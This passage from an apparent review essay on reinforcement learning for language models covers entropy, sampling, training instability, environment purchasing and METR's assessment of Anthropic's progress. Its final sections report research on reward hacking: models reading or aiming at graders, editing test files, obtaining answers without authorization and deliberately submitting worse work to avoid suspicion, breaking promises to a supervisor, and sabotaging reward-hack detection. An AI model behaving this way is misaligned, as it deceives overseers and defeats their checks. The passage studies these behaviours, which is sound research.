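| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

After entropy under GRPO had bottomed out, entropy under KL-Cov stayed more than ten times higher. The gain was modest for the smaller model and considerable for the larger one.

This evidence gives reasonable support to the claim that very low entropy can stop a run, but little support for using entropy to measure progress. Entropy falls and scores rise in nearly every run, so a formula that links them will fit well whether or not one causes the other. In ScaleRL, runs with small and large batches had almost identical entropy at each step, but the large-batch run did much better on outside tests. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods at two model sizes and found that their ranking by accuracy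 did not match their ranking by entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early and still finished at 71.0% on MATH500 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 77.2% for DAPO, the best method on that test.

Too much entropy can also make the reward collapse. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) filtered updates by how much they changed entropy. The reward collapsed after about 700 steps when the filter let through more of the updates that raise entropy, and after about 150 steps when it blocked more of the updates that lower entropy. A method that only pushes entropy up can therefore make training collapse sooner than one that leaves entropy alone.

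### Tasks that have become too easy or stay too hard

As a model improves, more of its groups of sampled answers are entirely correct and give no training signal. DAPO reports that the share of problems with such groups rose throughout training. The remaining groups then produce a weaker and noisier update, so progress slows even though the model could still learn from other problems.

Dynamic sampling, the change that took DAPO from 42% to 50%, keeps drawing problems until the batch is full of groups with both successes and failures. If 40% of groups are mixed, the trainer has to draw two and a half times as many problems as the batch holds. The DAPO team found that training still reached a given score sooner, partly because a few very long attempts take up most of the generating time anyway. ScaleRL requires less generation because it leaves out groups with all successes or all failures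 without replacing them. It also permanently retires any problem with a past pass rate of 90% or more. Adding either step to a simpler recipe raised the ceiling. Permanent retirement relies on the model not forgetting how to solve those problems, while the adaptive environments in the last section don't depend on that assumption.

Neither method helps much with the hardest problems. With groups of 16, a problem with a pass rate of 1% produces a mixed group only 15% of the time, so dynamic sampling discards it the other 85%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes DAPO for this, saying it ends up training on a narrow band of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* and *Knapsack RL* both vary the number of attempts per problem, giving hard ones more chances to produce a success.

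*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's sampling but multiplies the advantage of rare correct answers on hard problems, a change of fewer than 30 lines of code. This strengthens the training signal from a lone correct answer but has no effect when every answer in a group is wrong. Those problems can still be addressed with more attempts, temporary help, or easier versions of the task.

### Unstable updates

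Some curves flatten because the updates go wrong, and these often fall afterward. The most useful warning sign in Khatri and colleagues' runs was truncation, the share of attempts that hit the length limit before finishing. With batches of 768, runs usually became unstable once truncation reached 10 to 15%, and they did not recover without intervention. Their early baseline failed this way at around 3,500 GPU-hours, and a GRPO run at around 6,000. In ScaleRL runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, truncation stayed below 5% for over 90% of training, and with Scout it stayed below 2% throughout.

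Scoring a truncated attempt as a failure penalizes reasoning that may have been sound but slow, while leaving it out shrinks the batch and makes the update noisier. DAPO gained six points by leaving such attempts out rather than scoring them as failures. ScaleRL avoids most of the problem by interrupting long attempts with a message that time is up and the model should answer now.

GRPO's averaging can encourage long responses. It gives every response equal weight, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response. GRPO therefore barely penalizes gibberish and repetition in very long failed responses. DAPO's fourth change gives all tokens the same weight. This raised the AIME score by only one point, but response length then grew more steadily.

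A run can also fail long after it seems safe. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown to the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer had fallen from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every attempt then failed, so most groups gave no training signal, and the model never recovered. Clip-Cov is a remedy for falling entropy, and it did not prevent this different kind of failure.

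Stale attempts, written by an earlier version of the policy, also cause trouble. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that extra updates per batch made entropy collapse much faster and generally lowered test scores, while larger batches and groups barely affected entropy. Khatri and colleagues let the policy run up to eight updates ahead without harm, but their generators received every new version immediately.

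GSPO, a loss that computes one probability ratio for a whole response, reached nearly as high a ceiling as CISPO but sometimes diverged in the middle of a run. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the smaller model but failed repeatedly with Scout. Khatri and colleagues looked for a bug that would explain the divergence and did not find one.

### Repeated data

Almost every long training run goes through its problems many times. A model that sees the same problem often enough may memorize the answer without learning anything more general, so the training reward keeps rising while the score on new problems stops improving.

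Tan and colleagues tested how many times a model can train on the same problems before its performance suffers. They held the total number of problems in a run constant and varied how many were distinct, keeping the same mix of difficulty and the same order from easy to hard. In a run of 50,000 problems, for instance, 25 repeats would mean 2,000 distinct problems and 100 repeats would mean 500. Up to 25 repeats did not significantly lower the final score on held-out problems, but at 100 repeats the model had clearly overfitted.

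This much repetition, more than most people would have guessed, may be safe partly because the model writes new attempts every time. A repeated problem still produces different mistakes and successes, whereas SFT shows the model the same solution again. Yue and colleagues' long run, with 29 passes over 2,000 problems, is near the edge of Tan and colleagues' safe range, and its later gains were indeed much smaller on the test problems than on the training problems.

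One remedy is to use environments that can generate as many new problems as needed. New problems of the same kind only keep the model from memorizing, and Zeng and colleagues got better results from a wider range of environments.

### Fixed models, fixed data and familiar tests

A fitted ceiling applies only to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe. It usually describes performance on problems much like those in training. Khatri and colleagues chose such problems because scores on outside tests are harder to predict, and they leave open how far the gains generalize. In their small-batch runs, scores on outside tests stagnated while the pass rate on held-out training-style problems was still rising, so a developer who watched only the fitted curve would have missed the stagnation.

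Tan and colleagues found even weaker transfer to other subjects. Training on mathematics steadily improved scores on every mathematics test they tried, from grade-school problems to AIME, but it barely helped with programming or science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues also fitted curves to outside tests. They could forecast mathematics scores reliably, but found programming and planning scores much more erratic.

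The curves also show average pass rates, so a ceiling of 0.61 could mean that the model solves 61% of the problems every time and the rest never, or that it solves every problem 61% of the time. The prospects for further training would be very different, because no group gives a signal in the first case and nearly all of them do in the second.

A model that has stopped improving on one set of tasks may still improve when trained on different ones. NVIDIA's ProRL model had stopped improving on its original tasks, but it improved again after training in Zeng and colleagues' new environments.

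## What developers of large models report

The companies that do the largest reinforcement learning runs publish little about them. The public evidence consists of launch posts, technical reports, interviews about what the companies buy, and one long inspection by outsiders. It covers training on a scale that university researchers cannot afford, and it shows that models got better as developers did more reinforcement learning. But developers also change many other things between models, so the evidence seldom shows how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

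### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the post that introduced o1, reported that the model's performance improved consistently with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Seven months later, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased both training compute and thinking by another order of magnitude for o3 and still saw clear gains. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, Nat McAleese, who worked on o3, credited its lead over o1 to the larger amount of reinforcement learning.

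The claim about o1 seems to concern one model after different amounts of training, much like the curves in the last section. The comparison between o1 and o3 is less direct because OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use tools such as web search and Python, which can change scores a great deal. With Python, o3 scored 98.4% on AIME 2025, and OpenAI warns against comparing that figure with the scores of models without tools.

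OpenAI compared o3 with o1 at the same latency and cost, and o3 still did better, so longer thinking cannot be the whole explanation. The starting model, the training data and the tools remain possible causes. In the o3 post, OpenAI did not give the number of GPU-hours or the share used for reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot place the model on a fitted curve.

A gain from one tenfold increase in compute is also weak evidence about how close a model is to its ceiling. In the invented run from the last section, the first two tenfold increases each added about 13 points, and the third added very little. After either of the first two, a company could truthfully have reported that performance was still rising with compute.

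Companies also have little reason to describe failed runs in a launch post, though Khatri and colleagues did publish some of theirs. Leaving failures out makes the successful recipe look better than it is. Suppose a company tries ten equally good recipes whose scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above the mean, and the company may credit the recipe for that lead.

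Tenfold increases cannot continue for long. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, the compute used for reasoning training will eventually grow no faster than total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year. If reinforcement learning started at 1% of this growing total and its compute increased tenfold every seven months (the time between the releases of o1 and o3), its share would reach 4.5% after one increase, 20% after two and 88% after three. A fourth increase would require more than all the training compute available.

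Scores would then rise more slowly even if the training kept working as well as before. If each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, a fourfold increase adds about 60% as many. Fourfold growth each year would therefore add about a third as many points per year as tenfold growth every seven months did.

### Apodex 1.1 and the missing comparisons

Developers that release their models' weights usually say more about how they trained them. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a model for long professional tasks, with a smaller version of 35 billion parameters. The Apodex team first trained the model with SFT on examples of reasoning, using tools, recovering from errors, delivering finished work and coordinating several agents. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model's decisions over long tasks in three kinds of environment, built around files, search and code.

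The team defines each task by its instruction, grader, starting files, permitted actions, budget and required outputs. For example, a financial task might provide three years of accounts, require a workbook of growth rates and allow 100 tool calls. A final check could recompute the figures and trace each one to its source.

The model may also have a tool for checking its work as it goes, but the team keeps this tool separate from the final check. Final checks can include software tests, recomputation, comparison with sources, written rubrics and human review. Only some of these would give a verifiable reward.

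The Apodex team argues that adding environments helps only if they are varied, realistic and checkable. A model that practices in unrealistic environments learns actions that fail with real tools. If the environments are realistic but few, the model may learn only those workflows. Without a proper check, it is rewarded for activity that only looks useful. Experiments with RLVE, SCALER and CodeGym support parts of this argument, especially the value of variety.

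Two comparisons in *Apodex 1.1* do not isolate the effect of the training. The first tests the model as a single agent and then as the lead of a team of agents, which measures the benefit of the team arrangement for a model that has already learned to coordinate. The second compares the new 35-billion-parameter model with its predecessor, Apodex 1.0 mini, and finds a marked improvement. However, the developers expanded both the environments and the coordination training between the two versions, so the improvement cannot be attributed to either change alone.

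To separate the effects of the new environments and the coordination examples, the team would need at least four training runs from the same base model, one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. Measuring the effect of reinforcement learning would take another run that used the same compute for more supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek's scores for R1's intermediate versions come closer to such a comparison, but each stage built on material from earlier ones.

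The team uses failures from real use and errors on benchmarks to identify gaps in the model's abilities, then creates tasks to fill those gaps. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it also makes higher scores on those benchmarks weaker evidence of general improvement, even if no test question enters the training data.

### What developers pay for tasks

Developers' purchases show what they think they lack. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI in early 2026, nine on calls and nine in writing. Many of them work for companies that sell environments, which gives them a reason to describe good ones as scarce and worth paying for. The price per task is one of the better-supported figures, because a researcher at a newer AI laboratory confirmed the range a seller had given.

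| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The figure for exclusive rights comes from two founders of environment companies, and the one for a detailed replica comes from a single interviewee.

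A replica can support hundreds of tasks. Over 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each task, and a $300,000 replica adds $1,500. Coding environments often contain only one task, because setting up a copy of a repository is relatively cheap.

Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 in compute per task. At that rate, a $200 task costs $2,600 to buy and use, and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. If 50% of the cheap tasks and 90% of the expensive ones are sound, each sound task costs $5,200 from the cheap supplier and about $4,900 from the expensive one. The cheap supplier would be better only if at least 54% of its tasks were sound.

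Those shares are invented, and a developer can lower the cost of bad tasks by testing them before training. The $2,400 estimate comes from a company that benefits when customers pay for quality. Still, the calculation shows why a laboratory might pay ten times as much for a task it trusts.

Spending on environments is large but much smaller than spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion spent entirely on tasks would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them. Training on them at $2,400 each would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion. For comparison, projections put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $19 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure.

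Investors were still funding the market in mid-2026. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that Bespoke Labs had raised $40 million by July, partly from individuals who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The company builds simulated firms with large codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads. It is betting that agents need better practice environments more than bigger models. Its funding shows that investors find this plausible, but testing it would take a training experiment.

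Purchases of environments can understate how much reinforcement learning laboratories do, because laboratories also build their own environments, partly to keep their training priorities secret and to avoid paying suppliers' margins. Purchases can also overstate it, because laboratories also use purchased environments to test models and to collect successful attempts for SFT or mid-training. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the leaders tend to prefer SFT because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Suppliers often do not know how customers use their environments.

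### Choosing tasks by pass rate

Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at a new task at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that meets the first standard can still miss the second, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time may fail all 64 attempts.

| True pass rate | Groups of 16 that give a signal | No success in 64 attempts | No success in 128 attempts |
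|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 53% | 28% |
| 2% | 28% | 27% | 8% |
| 3% | 39% | 14% | 2% |

A developer who requires at least one success in 64 attempts will reject more than a quarter of tasks with a true pass rate of 2%. Doubling the number of attempts reduces that share to 8% but also doubles the compute needed for the test.

A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the grader is wrong. One founder addresses this by having a second person attempt the task without seeing the answer. If that person succeeds, the task is possible, and the developer can keep it for later. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%.

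One person suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%, earlier than in ScaleRL, which discards problems at 90%. Lack of signal cannot be the reason, because at a pass rate of 70%, 99.7% of groups of 16 attempts still contain both a success and a failure. In the one-logit model with the plain policy gradient, the pass rate at that point still grows at 71% of its maximum speed.

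A more likely explanation is that the same attempts might teach the model more on a harder task. If the model already solves a task 70% of the time, its success rate can rise by at most 30 points. Whether discarding that task is wise also depends on how well the model retains what it has learned. Barber and Denain gathered these thresholds from interviews about working practice, and no interviewee offered an experiment comparing 70% with another cutoff.

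One interviewee also wanted tasks that share skills with one another, which did seem to help in the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues.

Demand for training tasks is moving from mathematics towards programming and office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said mathematics tasks are easy to make but training on them transfers less well to other abilities, which agrees with what Tan and colleagues found. Buyers also want longer tasks that involve several applications, which are harder to build. A laboratory researcher complained that many suppliers use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

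People on both sides of the market say that quality control is the main obstacle to making more tasks. Sellers can find experts, but they struggle to manage them, keep them motivated and check that they have not handed the work to a language model. Interviewees ranked resistance to reward hacking as their top criterion, and one founder said that getting a grader right takes many rounds of testing. These accounts suggest that the supply of good tasks limits progress at some laboratories, but they do not show how much faster a model would improve if the supply doubled.

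### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Outsiders rarely see enough of a developer's records to measure its progress, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined results from released and unreleased models and data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

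The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI calculates from benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates, which compare recent growth with the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
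| AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic advanced at 1.9 times its earlier rate, making nearly as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. Most estimates point to a substantial acceleration, but its size depends on the analysis, and the lowest estimate is close to no change. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR said the 1.9 figure might be too high because Anthropic's models may have become overfitted to the benchmarks and because the company's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

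Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the pace of progress before or after it. Results from unreleased internal models make that explanation hard to maintain, but outsiders cannot test those models.

AECI measures performance on tasks whose answers a grader can check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works best on such tasks, so the effects of a larger effort of this kind should appear there first. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in work that is harder to specify and grade.

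### Why the acceleration cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone

METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess very uncertain. It thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

AI assistance and reinforcement learning can both contribute to the same gain, because AI assistance is a way of doing research and reinforcement learning is a stage of training that the research can improve. If coding agents helped Anthropic build better reinforcement learning environments, the gain would come from both. If they helped select better pretraining text, the gain would come from AI assistance but not from reinforcement learning.

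Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gave it data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used in each domain. But as Bot Mutiny points out, METR published no acceleration figures for individual stages of training. The 80% figure therefore does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a larger role for reinforcement learning. Progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and most of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor, but only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may have done so later because it began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning later.

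Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first part of this argument. The researchers fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. They found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which they attribute to reasoning models. But those models combine reinforcement learning with longer thinking, so this analysis does not separate their effects either.

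The resemblance between the two companies hints at a common cause, but nostalgebraist's data for Anthropic are sparse, and similar changes can have different causes. A single large increase in reinforcement learning would raise scores once. To keep scores rising faster, a company has to keep adding compute or better tasks or methods, and AI assistance could supply some of these. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings similarly. Progress may have sped up for several reasons at first, and AI assistance may now be the main reason it stays fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study, and notes that the evidence for AI assistance's current role is redacted.

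METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That does not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can move compute from one training stage to another. If reinforcement learning's share of a fixed total rose from 5% to 30%, its compute would increase sixfold.

Compute for experiments is another possible cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

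$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

If AI doubled effective labor and the company doubled its research compute, progress would double, with labor accounting for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration when the extra compute is counted separately. Part of the disagreement with METR is about how to assign credit, since the company may have bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive.

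Another reason for caution about AI's share of progress is how much it would have to increase research labor. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress through AI assistance alone would take a four- to ninefold increase in effective research labor at first, and perhaps tenfold by now, because improvements become harder to find. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees gave estimates as high as twelvefold. EconoTimes reports that METR gave the polls little weight because respondents had deliberated little, and that METR found AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks on their own.

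Anthropic could run a test to better measure how much of its progress came from reinforcement learning. It would take its pretrained models from October 2025 and October 2026 and train copies of each separately with each year's reinforcement learning methods and environments, at equal compute. If the newer methods improved both models much more than the older methods did, reinforcement learning would explain much of the progress. If the newer pretrained model led by the same margin under both sets of methods, earlier training would explain that lead. Databricks ran a small version of this test when it swapped the trained and untrained parts of its search agent.

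## Cases where the reward rises and the task is not done

An automatic check can reward a model that hasn't done the task. Suppose a model has to write a function that counts the working days between two dates, and the grader runs the function on three pairs of dates. A correct function passes, but so does one that returns the three expected numbers without calculating them. Both earn a reward of 1, so the update reinforces both. Getting a high score without doing what the task's designer intended is called reward hacking.

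More tests would make this trick harder, but any finite set covers only part of what a function should do. In a software repository, the model can also use things the designer never meant it to use. One researcher warned Barber and Denain that a model may look up a solution or find it in later versions of the project's code. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that current models also train on test data and play down problems in their work.

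### How a shortcut spreads

Hill climbing treats a shortcut like any other behavior that scores well. In a toy model by Geodesic, honest work gets the reward on 80% of tasks and a shortcut always gets it. If one attempt in a group of 16 uses the shortcut and 12 of the 15 honest attempts succeed, GRPO gives each rewarded attempt an advantage of +0.48 and each failure −2.08. The honest attempts therefore average −0.03, while the shortcut gets +0.48. If the task is too hard for any honest attempt to succeed, the shortcut gets +3.9, the same as any lone success among 16.

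Shortcuts therefore spread fastest on hard tasks. In the one-logit model with the plain policy gradient, a shortcut that starts in 1% of attempts takes 540 units of time to reach 50% if honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, but only 120 units if they succeed 10% of the time.

A careful cold start can delay a shortcut, but the shortcut can still spread later if it earns more reward than honest work. In Geodesic's simulations, when honest work and the shortcut began equally likely, the model learned the shortcut. When the shortcut began much rarer, the model learned honest work first, but further training eventually favored the shortcut because it still scored higher. With small groups and large steps, some runs found the shortcut early even from starting points where the exact gradient led to honest work.

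Geodesic holds the success rate of honest work at 80%. In real training that rate can rise, which shrinks the shortcut's lead, but losing the lead doesn't by itself remove a habit that has already spread. Longer runs also favor shortcuts by giving the policy more chances to find them. A shortcut that the policy tries once in 100,000 attempts would turn up about 50 times in a run as long as R1-Zero's.

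Training with a flawed check doesn't always reinforce the mistakes it accepts. The faulty MBPP tests described earlier accepted some wrong programs, yet the model trained on them did not learn to write more such programs. For training to reinforce a mistake, the policy has to produce it, and it has to score better than the alternatives.

### Cases from training and testing

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) worked with checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 that had gone through reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. They also collected cases from other developers' system cards, the documents companies publish about a model's behavior and risks. The table gives the measured rates.

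| Model | What the researchers observed | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Two o3 checkpoints | Written reasoning about the grader | 30–32% of attempts |
| Two o3 checkpoints | A final action aimed at the grader | 39–42% of attempts |
| Two o3 checkpoints | Searching for the grader or reading it | Up to a third of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8, during training | Internal signs of awareness of a grader, with no mention of grading in the prompt or the model's reasoning | About 5% of sampled attempts |

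The o3 figures come from tests built to bring this behavior out, so they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Actions aimed at the grader were more common than written reasoning about it, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have missed some of those actions.

Højmark and colleagues describe other cases without giving rates. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model used its submissions to gain information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that obtained the correct answers without authorization and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

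Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, deliberately induced reward hacking in two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. It trained them on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, without checking how the model had reached it. Both models learned to edit the test files. Barber and Denain say that models have become better at avoiding reward hacking over the past year.

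### What else a model learns from exploiting its environments

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) tests whether a model that learns to edit test files also learns anything broader. The researchers started from a pretrained model and gave it information about some shortcuts, either by training it on documents that described them or by mentioning them in the prompt. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments where those shortcuts worked.

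The model learned the shortcuts, and it also began to behave worse in situations that offered no coding reward. It cooperated with malicious requests, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developer's aims. When the team asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The team found three mitigations that worked:

- **Preventing the shortcuts.** A model that never learned to exploit the environments did not develop the wider problems.
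- **More varied safety training.** Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chats but left it misaligned on agentic tasks. Training on a wider range of situations did better.
- **Inoculation prompting.** During training, the prompt told the model that exploiting the environment was acceptable. The model still used shortcuts more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

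Inoculation prompting probably works because a model that has permission to take a shortcut isn't practicing disobedience when it takes one. But Højmark and colleagues call it only a partial remedy and cite a later study in which the method still led to undesirable behavior in other situations.

The experiment shows that a faulty grader can cause harm well beyond the tasks it grades. It doesn't show how often a model would discover the shortcuts by itself, because the researchers supplied them and chose environments where they would work.

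### Whether models learn to aim at the score

This spread may arise because training teaches a model to work out what its grader rewards and then provide it. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims at the score acts exactly like one that aims at the task whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The difference matters when the grader is absent or wrong. Reward-seeking also weakens safety tests, since a model may behave well because it expects the test to reward good behavior.

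The researchers changed what each model believed about the grader and checked whether its behavior followed. They did this by fine-tuning each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals, because stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well: a capable model may recognize the test and do what it thinks the evaluators want. In one version of the documents, OpenAI's code grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. The other version reverses these preferences. The documents never show an AI model following either preference.

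The documents need to show the two authorities disagreeing. In early trials, they described only one authority at a time, and models inferred that the others agreed with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership would want them too.

With two opposed authorities, let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be the share of programs with feature $f$ when the grader $G$ prefers it and the other authority $D$ prefers the alternative. The basic measure is

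$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive value means that the model's choices favor the grader. Højmark and colleagues convert both shares to log-odds before subtracting, so that a change from 90% to 95% isn't treated as small just because it's near the maximum.

The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in most comparisons. The exceptions came from the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four tests.

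The team then applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run, averaging three features of coding style over 14 tests. The grader's influence grew during training, while the differences between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

Another experiment examined honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

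| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were higher when the grader rewarded completion, by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

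Learning to exploit tests had a similar effect. On short Python tasks, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for Redwood's version that edits test files. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

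Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, as Højmark and colleagues describe it, also offers some support. The model's internal activity differed between environments that were easier to exploit and those that were harder, and the difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell.

The o3 result comes from one training run on mostly short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to published checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have influenced the model as intended. Højmark and colleagues had warned that the method needed a lot of adjustment and that a negative result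 on a new model would be hard to interpret. So far, the evidence shows that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that it usually does.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research, where Højmark works, has since studied why a trait becomes more common during training. Its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal way to measure the training pressures behind such changes. The team checked the method on several models and training pipelines.

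An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. For example, if a run of 100,000 attempts uses 10 environments, the model gets 10,000 attempts in each to learn tricks that work only there. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 100 attempts in each, but it can still use all 100,000 to practice a strategy that works everywhere.

The post explores this idea with a toy model that divides attempts in each environment into those that reason about the grader and those that don't. Let $p$ be the share that do, $s$ their average reward (the "reward-seeking skill") and $l$ the average reward of the rest (the "local skill"). The expected reward is then

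$$R = ps + (1-p)l$$

Training changes all three quantities at once:

1. The share $p$ grows when $s$ is larger than $l$, because reasoning about the grader then earns more. The push on its logit is $p(1-p)(s-l)$, so it starts out weak if such reasoning is rare.
2. Each skill improves with use. When $p$ is small, nearly all attempts improve the local skill, which may overtake $s$ before reward-seeking has spread.
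3. Progress in one environment carries over to others. In the simplest version of interest, the habit of reasoning about the grader transfers well and local skills hardly transfer at all.

The outcome is a race. Suppose that $s$ stays at 0.6 while $l$ starts at 0.2 and follows the S-curve of the one-logit model. The local skill catches up after about 8.2 units of time, and until then the lead of reward-seeking averages about 0.23. Multiplying the two gives a total lead of $G \approx 1.86$. If the habit transfers fully, $n$ environments push it $n$ times as hard. While $p$ is small it then grows at about $np^2(s-l)$, so it takes off before the local skill catches up only if

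$$n > \frac{1}{p_0 G}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting share. With these invented values, reward-seeking wins with more than about 54 environments if it starts in 1% of attempts, and with more than about 540 if it starts in 0.1%. *Physics of RL* reports the same kind of relationship. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the boundary is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The pattern persisted in simulations where environments differed from one another and transfer weakened with distance.

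The result depends heavily on the assumption that local skills transfer poorly. In CodeGym, practice with artificial tools helped a model handle customer requests, so honest skills such as planning can transfer too. A reader commented on the post that arithmetic also generalizes widely without being a form of reward-seeking. Training on varied environments should favor any strategy that works in many of them, including checking one's work, but the toy model groups such strategies with tricks that work in only one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is also too simple a category, because the reasons for expecting it make a family of related motivations plausible too.

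The toy model also assumes that thinking about the grader helps. If the task description is complete and the grader is accurate, there may be little to gain from guessing what the grader rewards. In the worked example, lowering the reward-seeking skill from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the number of environments needed at a 1% start from about 54 to about 630. Reward-seeking can still become dominant, however, if its skill improves fast enough with practice.

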